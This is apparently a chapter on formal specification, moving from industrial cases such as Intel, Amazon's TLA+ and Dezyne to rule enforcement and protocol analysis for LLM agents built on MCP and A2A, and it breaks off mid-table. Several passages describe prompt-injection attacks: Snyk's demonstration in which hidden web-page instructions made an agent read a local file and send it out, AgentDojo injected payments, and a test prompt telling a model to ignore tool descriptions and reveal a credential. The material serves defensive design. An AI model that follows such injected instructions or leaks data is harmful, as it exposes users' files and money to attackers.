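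The companies' own software engineers specify which messages each component may send and receive in each state, using a notation close to ordinary programming. In a simplified cruise control, for example, the driver can set a speed only after switching the system on, and the throttle control must never be active while the driver is pressing a pedal. The tool then checks all reachable states for illegal ones and for deadlocks, in which components wait for each other forever. It also generates the C or C++ code.

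Interviewees reported better code near the hardware and less work finding defects, but the study contains no bug counts or costs. Four of the seven interviewees considered the approach quite scalable, usually because they could split a component that was too large to check. All seven said it was hard to use and especially hard to learn.

Complex algorithms mostly stay outside the Dezyne models because the language is poorly suited to expressing them. Components written by hand in other languages also stay outside, and Dezyne's guarantees depend on the assumption that these components obey their interfaces.

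### Checking a design and proving the code

Amazon's TLA+ work is design-level specification, so the model checker checks the design and not the code. In the refund system, such a check shows that the guard on `Pay` protects the 500-dollar rule, but not that the programmer typed 500 rather than 5000 in the harness. Newcombe and colleagues reply "we do not know" when Amazon's engineers ask how anyone knows that the code implements the verified design.

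The check is still useful, because an error in the design is very likely to carry over into the code. Tests are poor at finding such errors, especially ones that take 35 steps to appear. Finding one is worth spending a couple of weeks on a specification of a few hundred lines.

A full proof, like the one for the seL4 kernel, shows that everything the actual program can do agrees with its specification. Amazon uses proofs about code sparingly, for critical security boundaries. Brooker and Desai give the examples of Firecracker, which keeps customers' virtual machines apart, and Cedar, a language for access rules. Even for Cedar, the team proved properties of a version written for verification and then tested the production version against it.

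The other cases fall between these two. In B and Dezyne, software generates the code from a checked model, so programmers don't have to translate the design by hand, but the code generator still has to be correct. Microsoft's tool checked the driver's actual code, but only against particular rules. Ter Beek and colleagues mention Infer, a code analyser at Facebook, as a similar automatic tool. Intel checked nearly everything that one component does, using the same circuit description from which it built the chip. "Verified" can therefore mean that either a model of the system or the system itself was checked, and the check may cover anything from one rule to all of the system's behaviour.

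### Which conditions recur

| Condition | Line 14 | Intel | Microsoft | Amazon | Dezyne users |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Costly failure beforehand | None reported | Yes, the division bug | Yes, frequent crashes | No single one | None reported |
| Narrow subject | Yes, safety-critical functions | Yes, results of microinstructions | Yes, calls to Windows functions | Yes, core algorithms | Yes, messages between components |
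| Stable subject | Mostly | Mostly | Mostly | No | Unclear |
| Automatic checking | Mostly | Mostly, with expert guidance | Fully | Yes | Yes |
| Results inside normal work | Yes, the model becomes the code | Yes, nightly checks of the design | Yes, from the existing build script | Yes, engineers check their own designs | Yes, the model becomes the code |
| Reuse across many systems | Yes, other subways | Yes, later processors | Yes, thousands of drivers | Little | Unclear |
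| Regulator or certifier | A standard recommends it | No | Microsoft itself | No | Unclear |

In the first four cases, a mistake was expensive to undo after release, whether it affected a chip or a driverless train, lost a database record, or reached millions of PCs. An actual disaster was not necessary for success.

Regulators mattered little, as the surveys had already suggested. Ter Beek and colleagues note that the European railway standard EN 50128 highly recommends formal methods at its two highest safety levels, but on line 14 much of the pressure to use them came from the customer. Microsoft itself decided to make its checker compulsory, and Intel and Amazon had no outside certifier to satisfy.

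All five cases had a narrow scope, automatic checking and a place in normal work. In nearly all of them, though, only the checking was automated. Driver developers could run it at the press of a button because somebody at Microsoft had already written the rules, while in the other four cases people had to write a specification for each new product or design.

Formal specification seems to work even when the system being specified changes often. Intel's rules for arithmetic hardly change from one processor to the next, but Amazon's designs change constantly. Amazon's engineers see this as a reason to have a specification, because they can try out a change on it before they touch the running service. When Rath added a feature for moving data between data centres to the DynamoDB specification, the model checker found a subtle bug in the first design. The 1979 complaint that specifications change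 too fast is therefore weaker if the specification is short and the people who wrote it are still around.

Reuse matters most where the initial effort is large. Intel's specifications and scripts run to more than a million lines, and many of its proofs derive from those for the Pentium 4. O'Leary wrote in his slides, "The cost of verifying is less important than the cost of re-verifying". An Amazon specification mostly serves one system, but it takes only a few weeks.

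### A specification that probably nobody read

All five columns describe successes, so the table cannot show that any of these conditions causes success. A failed attempt with the same tool is more informative. *A supposedly worthwhile contract I'll never do again* (Helwer, 2025) describes writing TLA+ specifications for companies on contracts of one to three months. The clients had read that TLA+ worked well for distributed systems, but had no one who knew it and did not want to spend developers' time on training.

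The regular meetings went well. Helwer would ask what the system would do in some unusual situation, the developers would admit they hadn't thought of it, and the list of corrections to the design would grow. But the developers could not follow the specification. For example, they asked why it didn't model repeated requests, not seeing that its description of the network already allowed for them. Helwer suspects that nobody looked at the specification again after the contract ended.

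Helwer's explanation is that the main benefit of writing a specification is the thinking it requires. By the end, Helwer understood the system better than anyone on the development team, and then left. At Amazon, the people who did this thinking stayed, built the system and used the specification again for the next change. Helwer and Amazon used the same language, and both had a model checker available. This suggests that who writes the specification matters a good deal, although Helwer's clients may have differed from Amazon in other ways, such as how much a bug would have cost them.

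Helwer mentions a possible remedy, which is Wayne's practice of writing specifications with a member of the client's team. This is harder to sell because the client has to commit a developer's time before seeing any benefit.

### Why published cases overstate the success rate

Accounts like Helwer's are rare because disappointed companies have little reason to publish or answer surveys, and a contractor may never learn what happened to the specification. Helwer expects companies to tell each other about their disappointment, which can damage a method's reputation without leaving a record that researchers could count.

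The people who do publish usually have a stake in the result. Intel employees wrote the Intel paper, and Amazon employees wrote both Amazon articles. In the Dezyne study, one of the five authors works for Verum, which sells the tool, and Verum's management proposed the interviewees. Chiari and colleagues acknowledge that choosing interviewees this way may have excluded less enthusiastic users. Even so, five of the seven interviewees thought it possible to assess the quality of complex systems without formal methods, compared with 42% of the experts in the 2020 survey.

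The number of attempts is also missing. Newcombe and colleagues wrote that seven Amazon teams had used TLA+ and all had found value in it. They did not say how many engineers had looked at TLA+ and decided against it, and the later admission that many struggled suggests that quite a few did. If fifty teams try a method and only the five that succeed write papers, readers of those papers won't learn about the other forty-five.

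Costs are no better documented. Ter Beek and colleagues know of only one cost-benefit analysis of formal methods that covers both financial and economic effects, and it concerns railways.

Finally, authors tend to write about a project when it is doing well. The SLAM retrospective appeared more than ten years before Static Driver Verifier was retired, when the tool was growing and interns were adding rules that found real bugs.

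## Choosing which parts of an agent system to specify

The companies that succeeded with formal specification specified only selected parts of their systems. A team with an agent system also has to choose which parts to specify, and it usually starts from a policy written for human readers. That policy may contain both "Refunds above 500 dollars need approval" and "treat upset customers well", but only the refund rule translates well into a formula.

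### Four questions to ask about each rule

The team should first ask whether software at an enforcement point can observe everything the rule refers to. An enforcement point is the place outside the model through which every governed action must pass, which for the refund agent is the harness. Dantas and colleagues define a safety property as a formula over propositions derived from the sequence of actions and states, so the formula cannot refer to anything that no action or state reveals. It can refer to the amount of a refund, for example, but not to the customer's mood.

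Many terms are harder to classify. *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026) translates the customer-service rules of τ²-bench, a benchmark of simulated conversations, into the logical language Datalog. The rules for the benchmark's shop depend on the state of the system, such as how a customer originally paid for an order. Some of the rules for its airline depend on what the customer said, such as the reason for cancelling, so software has to extract that reason from the conversation first. Both kinds of rule give a strict yes or no, but the answer for these airline rules can be wrong if the software extracts the wrong reason or the customer lies.

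It also matters where a check gets its facts. *NOMOS* (Yu, Kim and Choi, 2026) describes a system that turns written policies into checks on tool calls. The system takes facts only from tool results and the user's messages, never from the model's own claims. Otherwise the refund agent could meet the approval rule by writing that it had approval.

People also need to agree on how a rule applies before it is formally specified. Yu and colleagues measured how often an unprotected agent broke the airline's policy when it made calls that changed something in the booking system. For the same agent behaviour, 66.3% of these calls broke the policy under a strict reading of the clause on customer confirmation, and 36.8% did under a more permissive reading. A company can find such disagreements with little effort by asking a few staff members to decide the same dozen past cases separately. If they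 disagree, whoever writes the formula will decide which reading applies.

It also matters whether the rule will outlast the next release. Teams often replace models and rewrite prompts, so a rule about money leaving the company will last longer than one about the wording of a prompt. Still, Amazon's designs showed that frequent change need not rule out a specification. Writing the 500 dollars as a named constant also helps, because managers will change the number more often than the rule.

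Finally, the team should estimate how much harm a breach would do. *Don't Make Models Guess Security and Safety* (Hong, She et al., 2026) argues that a cautious company needs to know whether it can rule out certain actions, not just how the agent usually behaves. In the study, replacing GPT-4o with GPT-5 cut the share of τ²-bench runs that broke a rule from 52% to 20%. Newer models probably do better, but a low rate offers little reassurance if a single breach can't be undone. Wrongly blocking an action also does harm, since a customer with a valid claim then has to wait.

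If software cannot observe what a term in a rule refers to, or people disagree about what the term means, the team cannot formalise the rule until it changes the rule or the tools, however serious a breach would be. If a breach would do little harm or the rule will soon be obsolete, the team can formalise the rule, but doing so is probably not worth the effort.

### Six rules for the refund agent

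The entries below are judgements about the hypothetical company, and a real one might answer differently.

| Rule | Observable in the harness? | Do people agree? | Will it last? | Cost of a breach | Where it belongs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refunds above 500 dollars need human approval | Yes, from the amount and the approval record | Yes | Yes, though the amount may change | High | Formal rule |
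| Verify the customer's identity before paying a refund | Yes, from the result of `verify_identity` | Yes | Yes | High | Formal rule |
| Send emails only to the address on the customer's account | Yes, from the recipient field | Yes | Yes | High, because personal data may leak | Formal rule |
| Refund only goods that arrived damaged | No, only the evidence the customer sends | Partly, since people argue about scratches | Mostly | Moderate | Formal rule for the evidence, human judgement for the damage |
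| Never promise a refund that is not yet approved | Not reliably, because the promise is free text | Mostly | Yes | Moderate | Test |
| Treat upset customers well | No | No | The aim will, but not its details | Usually low in a single case | Human judgement |

Even a rule as simple as the identity rule can be specified incorrectly. When Yu and colleagues had a language model extract rules from a policy, it turned "authenticate the user before any action" into a rule that blocked every tool until the user was authenticated. The blocked tools included the two that perform authentication, so no conversation could proceed. The refund company should therefore apply the requirement to `issue_refund` and not to all actions.

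No tool reports whether goods arrived damaged. The harness can require a photograph and a reason from a fixed list, and a staff member can look at the photograph. The formula should then contain a term such as `photo_on_file`, because later readers would take a term named `damaged` to mean that software has checked the damage.

For the rule about promises, staff can label a few hundred emails by whether they contain a promise, and the team can measure how often the agent writes one. A second language model could do some of the reading. This measurement doesn't guarantee that the agent will follow the rule. The team can also change the tools so that part of the rule becomes observable. A new tool, `send_refund_notice`, could take only an order number and let the harness fill in the amount from `approved`. If this tool replaced free-text emails about refunds, the agent could no longer make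 up an amount in those emails, but it could still do so in the chat.

Somebody has to read a sample of an agent's conversations to judge whether it treats upset customers well. Software can check for things like a reply within an hour or an apology in the first sentence. These may be sensible rules in their own right, but an agent could follow all of them and still infuriate customers.

*TellOnce* (2026) similarly sorts the lasting rules that coding agents learn from users' corrections. Code checks a rule if it can compute the answer directly, as with a word limit or a required field in a reply. A language model checks rules that need interpretation. If nobody can validate a reliable check, the rule remains as guidance to the agent. A check goes into use only after its judgements match the expected answers on example cases, and a team could reasonably require the same of its own tests.

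How many rules end up in the formal group depends on the agent's job. Hong and colleagues found that ordinary software checks could enforce 74% of the requirements in three benchmarks for specialised agents, and that 95% of these needed only simple checks, mostly on the arguments of a call. However, these benchmarks already stated their rules in verifiable form. Of the 80 agent security and safety benchmarks they reviewed, 61% gave no requirements and 24% gave only goals such as "If user requests anything unsafe, do not fulfill", without defining "unsafe". The few with verifiable rules all concerned agents with a bounded job. Formal specification therefore suits a refund agent well, but it probably suits a general assistant that can run any command on a computer much less.

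### Messages defined by beliefs

Agent researchers ran into the problem of unobservable terms in the 1990s. They wanted programs from different makers to communicate, so they designed languages in which every message has a type, such as telling, asking or agreeing. One of the first was KQML (Knowledge Query and Manipulation Language). In *A semantics approach for KQML*, Labrou and Finin proposed defining its messages in terms of the agents' cognitive states.

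Its successor, FIPA-ACL, came from the Foundation for Intelligent Physical Agents, a standards body. FIPA (2002) defines 22 types of message in logic. When agent *i* informs agent *j* that φ is true, the definition is:

```
FP:  Bᵢ φ ∧ ¬Bᵢ (Bifⱼ φ ∨ Uifⱼ φ)
RE:  Bⱼ φ
```

FP is the condition for sending the message, and RE is the effect the sender wants. Bᵢ φ means that *i* believes φ. The rest of the first line means that *i* does not think *j* already has a view on φ, whether certain (Bif) or uncertain (Uif). The intended effect is that *j* comes to believe φ. An agent that implemented a message type had to follow its definition.

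Suppose a billing agent tells the refund agent that the refund on order 1182 has gone out. Anyone with access to the company's ledger can check whether it has, but FIPA's condition is that the billing agent believes it has. An agent that is honestly mistaken therefore complies with the standard, while one that tries to lie but happens to be right does not. Nobody could identify either case using only a log of messages and payments.

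In 1998, the computer scientist Munindar Singh objected to this approach, arguing that a standard is of little use unless people can test for compliance and find out which component is at fault when communication fails. Most programs contain nothing labelled as beliefs, and two programs with identical lists of beliefs may still act differently, so compliance depends on what the programmer writes in the documentation. Singh's *A Social Semantics for Agent Communication Languages* concluded that definitions based on beliefs and intentions don't suit most applications, because outsiders have no uniform way to determine what independently built agents believe and intend.

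Singh also thought that the conditions ruled out normal behaviour. A buyer may want to close a negotiation by repeating the agreed price, but the seller already knows the price, so an `inform` message would violate them. The definitions also assume that agents are sincere, which is strange for software that is supposed to bargain. FIPA acknowledged in a footnote that an agent might have reasons to be insincere, such as protecting confidential information, but declared these cases out of scope.

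Wooldridge (1999), in *Verifying that Agents Implement a Communication Language*, framed the objection as a conformance problem, in which one must decide whether a program respects a language's defined meaning whenever it communicates. This was impossible for FIPA's language because nobody knew how to attribute the required mental states to a program.

Wooldridge kept the mental word "know" but defined it in terms of program states. A program knows φ if φ is true in every situation where the program would be at the same point in its code with the same memory contents. If the refund harness adds a refund to `paid` only after the bank confirms it, then the harness knows, in this sense, that the bank has confirmed every refund in `paid`. An engineer can prove this from the code. In principle the definition also covers a language model, but in practice nobody can check every situation that would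 leave the model in the same state. Asking the model what it believes doesn't help, since the answer is just more generated text.

Developers could use FIPA's messages without their official meaning. JADE, a software platform for building agents that exchange these messages, did not itself explicitly take that meaning into account, according to the *Jade Semantics Add-on Programmer's guide*.

### Messages defined by public commitments

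Singh's alternative was to define a message by what it commits the parties to. *Toolsuite for Implementing Multiagent Systems Based on Communication Protocols* (2025) uses football to illustrate the public side of communication. A referee's call makes something a foul and changes the state of the game, but the same word from a player does not, because the effect depends on the speaker's role, which everybody can see.

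In FIPA's language, a billing agent that sends `agree` tells the refund agent that it intends to pay the refund. If the message is instead defined as a commitment, the billing agent owes the refund agent a payment of 300 dollars on order 1182 by Friday, provided that the customer's identity has been verified. Paying by Friday fulfils the obligation, and failing to pay by then breaks it. Anyone with the message log and the ledger can tell which happened without inspecting either agent's code. The deadline matters because it turns a liveness property (pay eventually) into a safety property (pay by Friday).

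A commitment doesn't show whether the other agent will keep it. Commitments also require a log that both sides trust and some consequence for a breach, which are both organisational and technical matters. Still, this approach has lasted better. *A Comparative Study of MCP and A2A for Inter-Agent Coordination* (2026) reports that many modern approaches prefer definitions based on publicly observable commitments, and *The Civilization Framework* (2026) cites later work that made them mechanically verifiable.

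The current tool protocols, MCP and A2A, mostly follow neither approach. *From Multi-Agent Systems and the Semantic Web to Agentic AI* (2025) explains that they leave a language model to interpret what a tool or agent offers, so again nobody can verify the meaning of a tool. According to *The Civilization Framework*, some recent systems have begun to reintroduce commitments, for instance as certificates that record what an agent has committed to.

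### Notation that hides an undecided term

Mathematical symbols can make a rule look more settled than it is. Yang, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *MCPSECBENCH*, present a formal definition of a secure MCP system. Their rule for the client, the component that passes requests to tools, is:

∀p ∈ P, Process(p) ⇒ (Secure(p) ∧ ValidTools(p))

In words, if the system accepts a user's prompt p for processing, then p is secure and the resulting tool calls are valid. The paper explains Secure(p) as compliance with global security invariants, meaning that p is not a malicious injection, but gives no procedure for deciding this. An appendix adds that a prompt is not secure if it contains a malicious instruction δ, but applying this requires already knowing whether δ is malicious. One of the test prompts tells the model to ignore the tool descriptions and show a credential. This is an attack if it comes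 from a stranger, but the same text might be a legitimate request from an administrator testing the system.

An SMT solver would accept the formula, but since nothing defines Secure, the solver could make it true of every prompt. ValidTools has the same weakness, because it requires tool calls to be appropriate to the user's intent. By contrast, the paper's rule for the protocol requires every received message to come unmodified from an authenticated sender, which software can check with digital signatures.

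The experiments in the paper don't depend on the formula. Yang and colleagues ran 17 types of attack, 15 times each, and used a language model to judge whether each attempt succeeded. Direct prompt injection never worked against Claude Desktop and always worked against Cursor. These results are useful, and the notation helps sort attacks by the component they affect. But a team that copied the client rule into its own specification would have nothing to enforce.

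A simple way to catch such terms is to replace the name with a nonsense word and ask a colleague to decide three cases from the definitions alone. The colleague can decide `r ∈ approved` by checking the set of approvals, but can't decide Secure(p) because the definitions give nothing to check.

Often the team can find a narrower condition that software can decide. In a banking test from AgentDojo, a benchmark of prompt-injection attacks, Yu and colleagues used a rule that allows payments only to recipients whom the user has named or who appear in the account's transaction history. Seven of the nine attack goals depended on whether the user had named the recipient. With this and the other rules in place, the attackers' success rate fell from 46.5% to zero in 288 attack runs. In eight of these runs, however, the agent sent an injected payment to a recipient from the account's history, which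 the rule permits. It also refused to pay a genuine bill whose account number appeared only in the bill. The team can foresee both kinds of error from the wording of the rule and decide whether to accept them before the agent handles any money.

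## Specifying tool and agent protocols

Part of an agent system's specification already exists in English. MCP and A2A have long documents that state what clients, servers and agents must do, and a team that builds on these protocols depends on those rules and is affected by whatever they leave out. *Formal Security Analysis of Agent Protocol Composition* (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes AgentThread, a procedure that turns such documents into TLA+ models and tests the resulting counterexamples on real software.

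They applied it to MCP, A2A and three other protocols. The Agent Network Protocol centres on proving agents' identities, the Agent Client Protocol connects code editors to coding agents, and the Agent Communication Protocol manages the life cycle of agents.

### From protocol text to a tested counterexample

Researchers begin by collecting the protocol's main text, schemas, examples and software development kit (SDK), a library for building programs that use the protocol. When these sources conflict, researchers give priority to the main text, then the schemas, then the SDK's code, and finally the examples. If this ranking does not resolve a conflict, they record it as an ambiguity.

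The next step is to extract clauses. Protocol documents use MUST for a requirement, SHOULD for a recommendation that developers may set aside for a good reason, and MAY for an option. Software finds these words and helps determine which party each clause binds, such as the client or the server. Every clause gets a link to its source and one of four labels for its force: must, should, may or not specified. A validator rejects any clause whose source passage is not in the document. This catches invented clauses, but not misread or overlooked ones. The MCP documents yielded 37 clauses.

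The clauses then become typed records, which have fixed fields so that a compiler can process them. One kind of record describes a step the system can take. Zheng and colleagues give the example of an agent that reads a local file after a tool has returned some content:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Who acts | The host |
| Trigger | A call to the file tool |
| What the step depends on | The text the model sees and the available tools |
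| What it changes | `local_file_read` becomes TRUE |
| Force | Not specified |
| Source | The clause on tool results |

Other records state the properties to check and name whoever is responsible for each control.

A compiler translates the records into TLA+. The trigger becomes a guard, and the change becomes an update to a primed variable, as in the refund specification. If a clause allows two readings, the model includes both. The model also labels every action as part of the protocol, an environment event (such as an expiring token) or an attacker's action, so a reader can see whether a counterexample needs an attacker.

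TLC, the model checker that Amazon's engineers used, then checks each invariant in a separate run, because it would otherwise stop at the first failure. The models are small. The one for MCP has three sessions, three tools and eight messages, and the search covers at most 12 operations. Any counterexample TLC finds is a real run of the model, but a pass does not rule out failures in longer runs or larger systems.

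Finally, the researchers replay the counterexamples. A hand-written adapter maps each action in the model to a call to the SDK, and software tests the invariant after every step. Some counterexamples can't be replayed, for instance because the SDK has no function for revoking a credential. The researchers then inspect the code and record that the function is missing.

### The delegation rule

One of the properties is that an agent may delegate only capabilities it holds. Zheng and Zhang (2026), in *AgentRFC*, the earlier version of the study, write it as an invariant:

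```
∀ a, b ∈ AgentID :  a ≠ b  ⇒  delegation[a][b] ⊆ original_caps[a]
```

Here `delegation[a][b]` is the set of capabilities that agent *a* has given to agent *b*, and `original_caps[a]` is the set that *a* had at the start. The formula means that an agent may delegate only capabilities it had at the start.

Suppose the refund agent hands payments to a billing agent, which sometimes uses an agent run by a courier company. Two actions are enough for a small model:

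```
Delegate(a, b, c)  ≜  c ∈ original_caps[a]
                      ∧ delegation′[a][b] = delegation[a][b] ∪ {c}

PassOn(a, b, c)    ≜  (∃ x ∈ AgentID : c ∈ delegation[x][a])
                      ∧ delegation′[a][b] = delegation[a][b] ∪ {c}
```

`Delegate` lets an agent give away a capability it had from the start, and `PassOn` lets it give away one it received from another agent. All other entries of `delegation` keep their values. At the start, only the refund agent has the capability `pay`, so `original_caps[billing]` and `original_caps[courier]` are empty.

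| State | Step leading to it | delegation[refund][billing] | delegation[billing][courier] | Rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (start) | {} | {} | Holds |
| 1 | Delegate(refund, billing, pay) | {pay} | {} | Holds |
| 2 | PassOn(billing, courier, pay) | {pay} | {pay} | Broken |

The rule fails in state 2 because {pay} is not a subset of the empty set. An agent that the refund company never approved can now pay out the company's money. TLC found a run of this kind in the model of A2A, where an attacker makes the second delegation.

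The formula is stricter than the English sentence. In state 1 the billing agent arguably does hold `pay`, on loan from the refund agent, and some companies would be happy for it to subcontract the work. To allow that, the team could replace `original_caps[a]` in the invariant with a larger set:

```
Held(a)  ≜  original_caps[a] ∪ UNION { delegation[x][a] : x ∈ AgentID }
```

The run in the table is then legal, and an agent breaches the rule only by giving away a capability it never received. But the looser rule fails if agents can withdraw capabilities. Suppose the courier's agent gives `pay` back to the billing agent, and the refund agent then withdraws its own grant. The courier's agent and the billing agent each still hold `pay` from the other, so the invariant is satisfied and both can go on paying refunds.

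Either version is easy to check in a model, where `delegation` is one table that covers every agent. A real A2A system may have no such table. The refund agent sees its own request to the billing agent, and the courier's agent sees only the request it receives. To enforce the rule, the company would need a central record of delegations, or credentials that only one named agent can use. The A2A specification recommends restricting credentials this way when they pass through a chain of agents, but does not require it.

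### Broken rules, missing rules and modelling errors

A failed check does not necessarily mean that anyone broke a rule. Zheng and colleagues therefore classify each failure by the clause behind it:

| What the protocol's text contains | Example | What a failure means |
|---|---|---|
| A "must" | MCP servers must sanitise what their tools return, but the SDK does not do this | Somebody broke a requirement |
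| A "should" | MCP recommends that access tokens expire, but a credential can remain valid after its session has closed | A recommendation is too weak or has no effect |
| Nothing | A2A does not limit what an agent may delegate | A requirement is missing |

Only failures in the first row violate the protocol. A maintainer can fix a breach of a written rule, but adding a missing rule requires a proposal to change the standard.

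A counterexample from TLC may also come from the researchers' own mistake, so they first check whether the protocol's documents allow every step. If the model contains behaviour that no source supports, they classify the counterexample as a model error. If the documents allow two readings without settling which is right, they classify it as an ambiguity. They treat the rest as gaps in the specification. The replay also separates software that does something its specification forbids from software that does something unsafe because the specification permits it.

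The replay is also the best protection against modelling errors, because if a real SDK reaches the same bad state, that state is not an artifact of the model. Findings without a successful replay depend more on the researchers' reading of the text. The paper does not report how many counterexamples turned out to be modelling errors, so readers cannot tell how often the procedure produces false alarms.

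The example of a broken requirement is debatable, because MCP's requirement applies to servers and an SDK is only a library for building them. The SDK's maintainers might reply that each server's author is responsible for the sanitising. However, the researchers also tested three official reference servers, which fetch web pages, query a database and work with code repositories, and every hidden instruction they tried passed through unchanged.

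### Results for five protocols

Of the 55 combinations of eleven checks and five protocols, 35 failed at the specification level, 10 passed, and 10 did not apply or went unchecked because of a protocol's scope. Implementation tests confirmed 12 of the 35 failures, and the other 23 concern only the specification. No protocol passed the checks on user consent, audit records, credentials or safe behaviour after an error.

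The figure of 12 may be too low. The paper's main table lists the Agent Client Protocol's failures as specification-only, but its test summary reports six failures in that protocol's SDK.

The researchers carried out 80 implementation tests: 64 on the SDKs of the five protocols, 7 on the MCP reference servers and 9 on combinations of protocols. For some tests, they inspected the code instead of running it.

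The largest group of failures comes from rules that the researchers consider necessary but the protocols lack. A protocol's designers may have left these rules to applications on purpose. A2A, for example, expects every agent to have its own rules about who may do what. The 35 findings therefore better measure how much work the protocols leave to their users than how many bugs the protocols contain.

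The researchers also built eight models of combinations, each joining two protocols, or two copies of the same one, through connecting software. Of the 43 security properties they checked in these models, 30 failed. In the combination of MCP and A2A, a tool returns text with a hidden instruction, the connecting software passes it on, and an A2A agent ends up with more authority than anyone granted it. Neither side's logs show the whole chain. Other combinations fail because an action that needs the user's consent under one protocol can go ahead without it if the connecting software routes it through the other.

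Strong identity checks did not prevent these failures. The Agent Network Protocol has the most built-in security, including encryption and verifiable identities. But an agent with a proven identity can still send a harmful instruction over an encrypted connection.

The evidence for the 30 failures is weaker than the evidence for failures in single protocols. Only two of the eight combinations have implementation tests, and the other six have been checked only in models. The failure rate also depends on which properties the researchers chose to check. Zheng and Zhang's March version reported 33 specification-level findings and 42 tests, and 20 of its 21 properties for combinations failed. In the June version, 12 of the 43 properties are positive controls, which check that the connecting software stays within its own permissions.

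### Two servers and a leaked file

The motivating case for the work on combinations is an attack demonstrated in *Prompt Injection Meets MCP* (2025), by the security company Snyk. The agent had two MCP servers, one for fetching web pages and one for converting files to a simple text format. A user asked it to fetch a page that an attacker controlled. The page contained hidden instructions to read a local file through the second server and send the contents out through the first, and the agent did both. The demonstration used GPT-4o mini, a small and now old model. A current model might ignore the hidden instructions, but nothing outside the model would have stopped the attack in this setup.

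The file server in this example did not check which files it was asked to read, so Zheng and colleagues simplify slightly when they present the failure as one of two correctly functioning servers. Snyk reported the missing check as a vulnerability, and the server's maintainer accepted a fix in May 2025. Their general point still holds after the fix, because a file server has to read some files and a web server has to contact some addresses. An attacker can still combine the two to leak any file that the file server may legitimately read. Every message in such an attack has the correct format, and each server does only what it was designed to do.

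No rule prohibited text from the network from triggering a file read followed by an outgoing message. Neither server can apply such a rule, because the fetching server has no information about whether the outgoing data came from a file, and the file server has none about where its output will go. A consent dialog, if there is one, typically shows the user a single call at a time. Only the host handles both calls, and MCP's architecture document gives it general responsibility for security policies. The host is therefore the natural place for the rule, but no clause requires a host to have it. Writing the rule requires specifying sequences and data flows rather than single messages.

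AgentThread records such a control as having no owner. It identifies 32 gaps across the four protocols with responsibility records. In 18 of them, the specification does assign responsibility, but the SDK has no mechanism for carrying it out. AgentThread found only one security control that a specification assigns and an SDK enforces, the Agent Network Protocol's identity check.

Problems are also harder to report when no one is responsible for the rule being broken. Someone who finds a bug in one server can write to its maintainer, but if they find a leak across two servers, both maintainers may reply that their part works as designed.

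The refund company can do a small version of this analysis without special tools. It can list the MCP and A2A clauses that its rules depend on, note whether each is a "must", "should" or "may", and name the component that enforces it. Where a clause is weaker than "must", or the company can't name a component that enforces it, it has to add its own check or accept the risk.

### The current specifications

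Both protocols have changed since Zheng and colleagues examined the November 2025 MCP specification and version 0.3.25 of an A2A SDK. A new MCP specification came out on 28 July 2026, which Model Context Protocol (2026) describes as the largest revision since launch, and A2A has reached version 1.0.

The biggest change to MCP is that it no longer has sessions. Previously, a client opened a session, received an identifier and attached it to every later request. Now each request carries everything the protocol needs, including the protocol version and the client's capabilities. A server that has to remember something between calls can return a handle, such as a shopping basket number, which the model sends back as an ordinary argument.

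This makes one of the study's invariants useless for MCP. In Zheng and Zhang's notation, it was:

```
session_state[s] = "CLOSED"  ⇒  credentials[s] = "REVOKED"
```

If a team updated its model to the new protocol but left the formula unchanged, the formula would hold in every run because no session would ever reach the state "CLOSED". A credential could still stay valid after the work is done. The team has to rewrite the formula to refer to something that still exists, such as the end of a task or the expiry of a token.

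Handles make some rules easier to check because they appear in the arguments of a call, where the harness can read them. But they also pass through the language model, which might send the wrong one by mistake or because of an injected instruction. A sensible new rule is that a server accepts a handle only from the user it issued the handle to. Software can check this against a list of handles and their users.

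Other changes strengthen existing rules. Earlier versions recommended that a server ask the user for input only while processing a request from the client, and this is now required. The changelog from Model Context Protocol (2026) also states that clients must not reuse credentials issued by one authorization server with another.

Input schemas can now also contain conditions. The refund company could require a photograph whenever the reason for a refund is "damaged", and software would reject a call without one before the tool runs. But MCP is phasing out its own logging feature in favour of general-purpose tools, so a rule about complete audit records has to refer to logs outside the protocol. The changes to the draft since July are minor, according to Model Context Protocol.

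In A2A 1.0, an agent that needs a credential or a person's approval puts the task into a state that marks it as needing further authorization. The client can then grant the request, refuse it or pass it up to its own client. Ghumare stresses that entering this state does not authorize anything, and that a credential obtained for one interruption does not automatically cover later messages on the same task. A formal rule for refunds should therefore require that approval of the particular payment was recorded, as the guard on `Pay` does, not just that the task has passed through this state.

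Agent cards may carry a digital signature, and version 1.0 specifies how to create and check one. A valid signature shows that nobody has altered the card since the key's owner signed it, but not that the owner can be trusted with the company's work.

Zheng and colleagues classified audit trails and a way to revoke credentials as missing requirements. Version 1.0 of the A2A specification recommends both, so they would now count as recommendations that an agent might ignore. The delegation finding probably still stands, because the specification leaves authorization boundaries to each agent and its authorization rules do not limit what an agent may pass on to another.

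Axios' *Google-backed agentic A2A protocol gets a new home* (2026) reports that MCP and A2A have both belonged to the Agentic AI Foundation since August 2026. The foundation could take responsibility for rules on how the two protocols work together, although housing both protocols does not by itself create those rules.

### What message rules cannot capture

Logic can capture the format of a call, the identity behind a signature and the order of events, such as A2A's rule that a completed task accepts no further messages. It can also capture delegation if the system records who delegated what to whom, because checking a delegation only requires comparing sets.

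The text a tool returns is as hard to control as the body of an email. AgentThread's models avoid this problem by including an attacker action that marks a response as compromised. TLC can then show that the protocol allows compromised text to influence the agent's later actions. Real web pages carry no such mark, so the model's invariant cannot serve as a run-time check.

The clause that servers must sanitise their output is the strongest kind of requirement, but it has the same weakness as the undefined term Secure(p). A test can show that a server removes nothing, as it did for the reference servers, but no formula over messages can establish that a server removed enough. Zheng and colleagues therefore limit their claims to how tool text affects the protocol and do not model the language model's internals.

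A team can still reduce the amount of free text. If the payment tool may return only "paid", "pending" or "failed", its output cannot contain an instruction. `fetch_page` cannot be restricted this way because it has to return whatever a page contains. Instead, the harness can record where the text came from and restrict what the agent may do after reading it, without having to interpret the text.

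## Specifying permissions for single tool calls

MCP and A2A leave each company to decide what its agents may do with the tools they can reach. A company can write these decisions as a policy, a set of machine-readable rules that state which tool calls an agent may make. An enforcement point checks each call against the policy, then runs or refuses it.

Programmers can write such rules as `if` statements in the harness, or keep them apart from its code by using Cedar, Amazon's open-source language for access rules. *Cedar* (Cutler, Disselkoen and colleagues, 2024) argues against `if` statements because programmers easily nest the conditions wrongly, auditors have to read the whole program to find out who may do what, and adding a role means changing code in several places.

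### Where the facts come from

A decision about a tool call depends on who is asking, which tool the call names, which arguments it contains and what else is true at the time. If the refund agent tries to pay 800 dollars on order 1182, the request might look like this:

| Part of the request | Value | Who supplies it |
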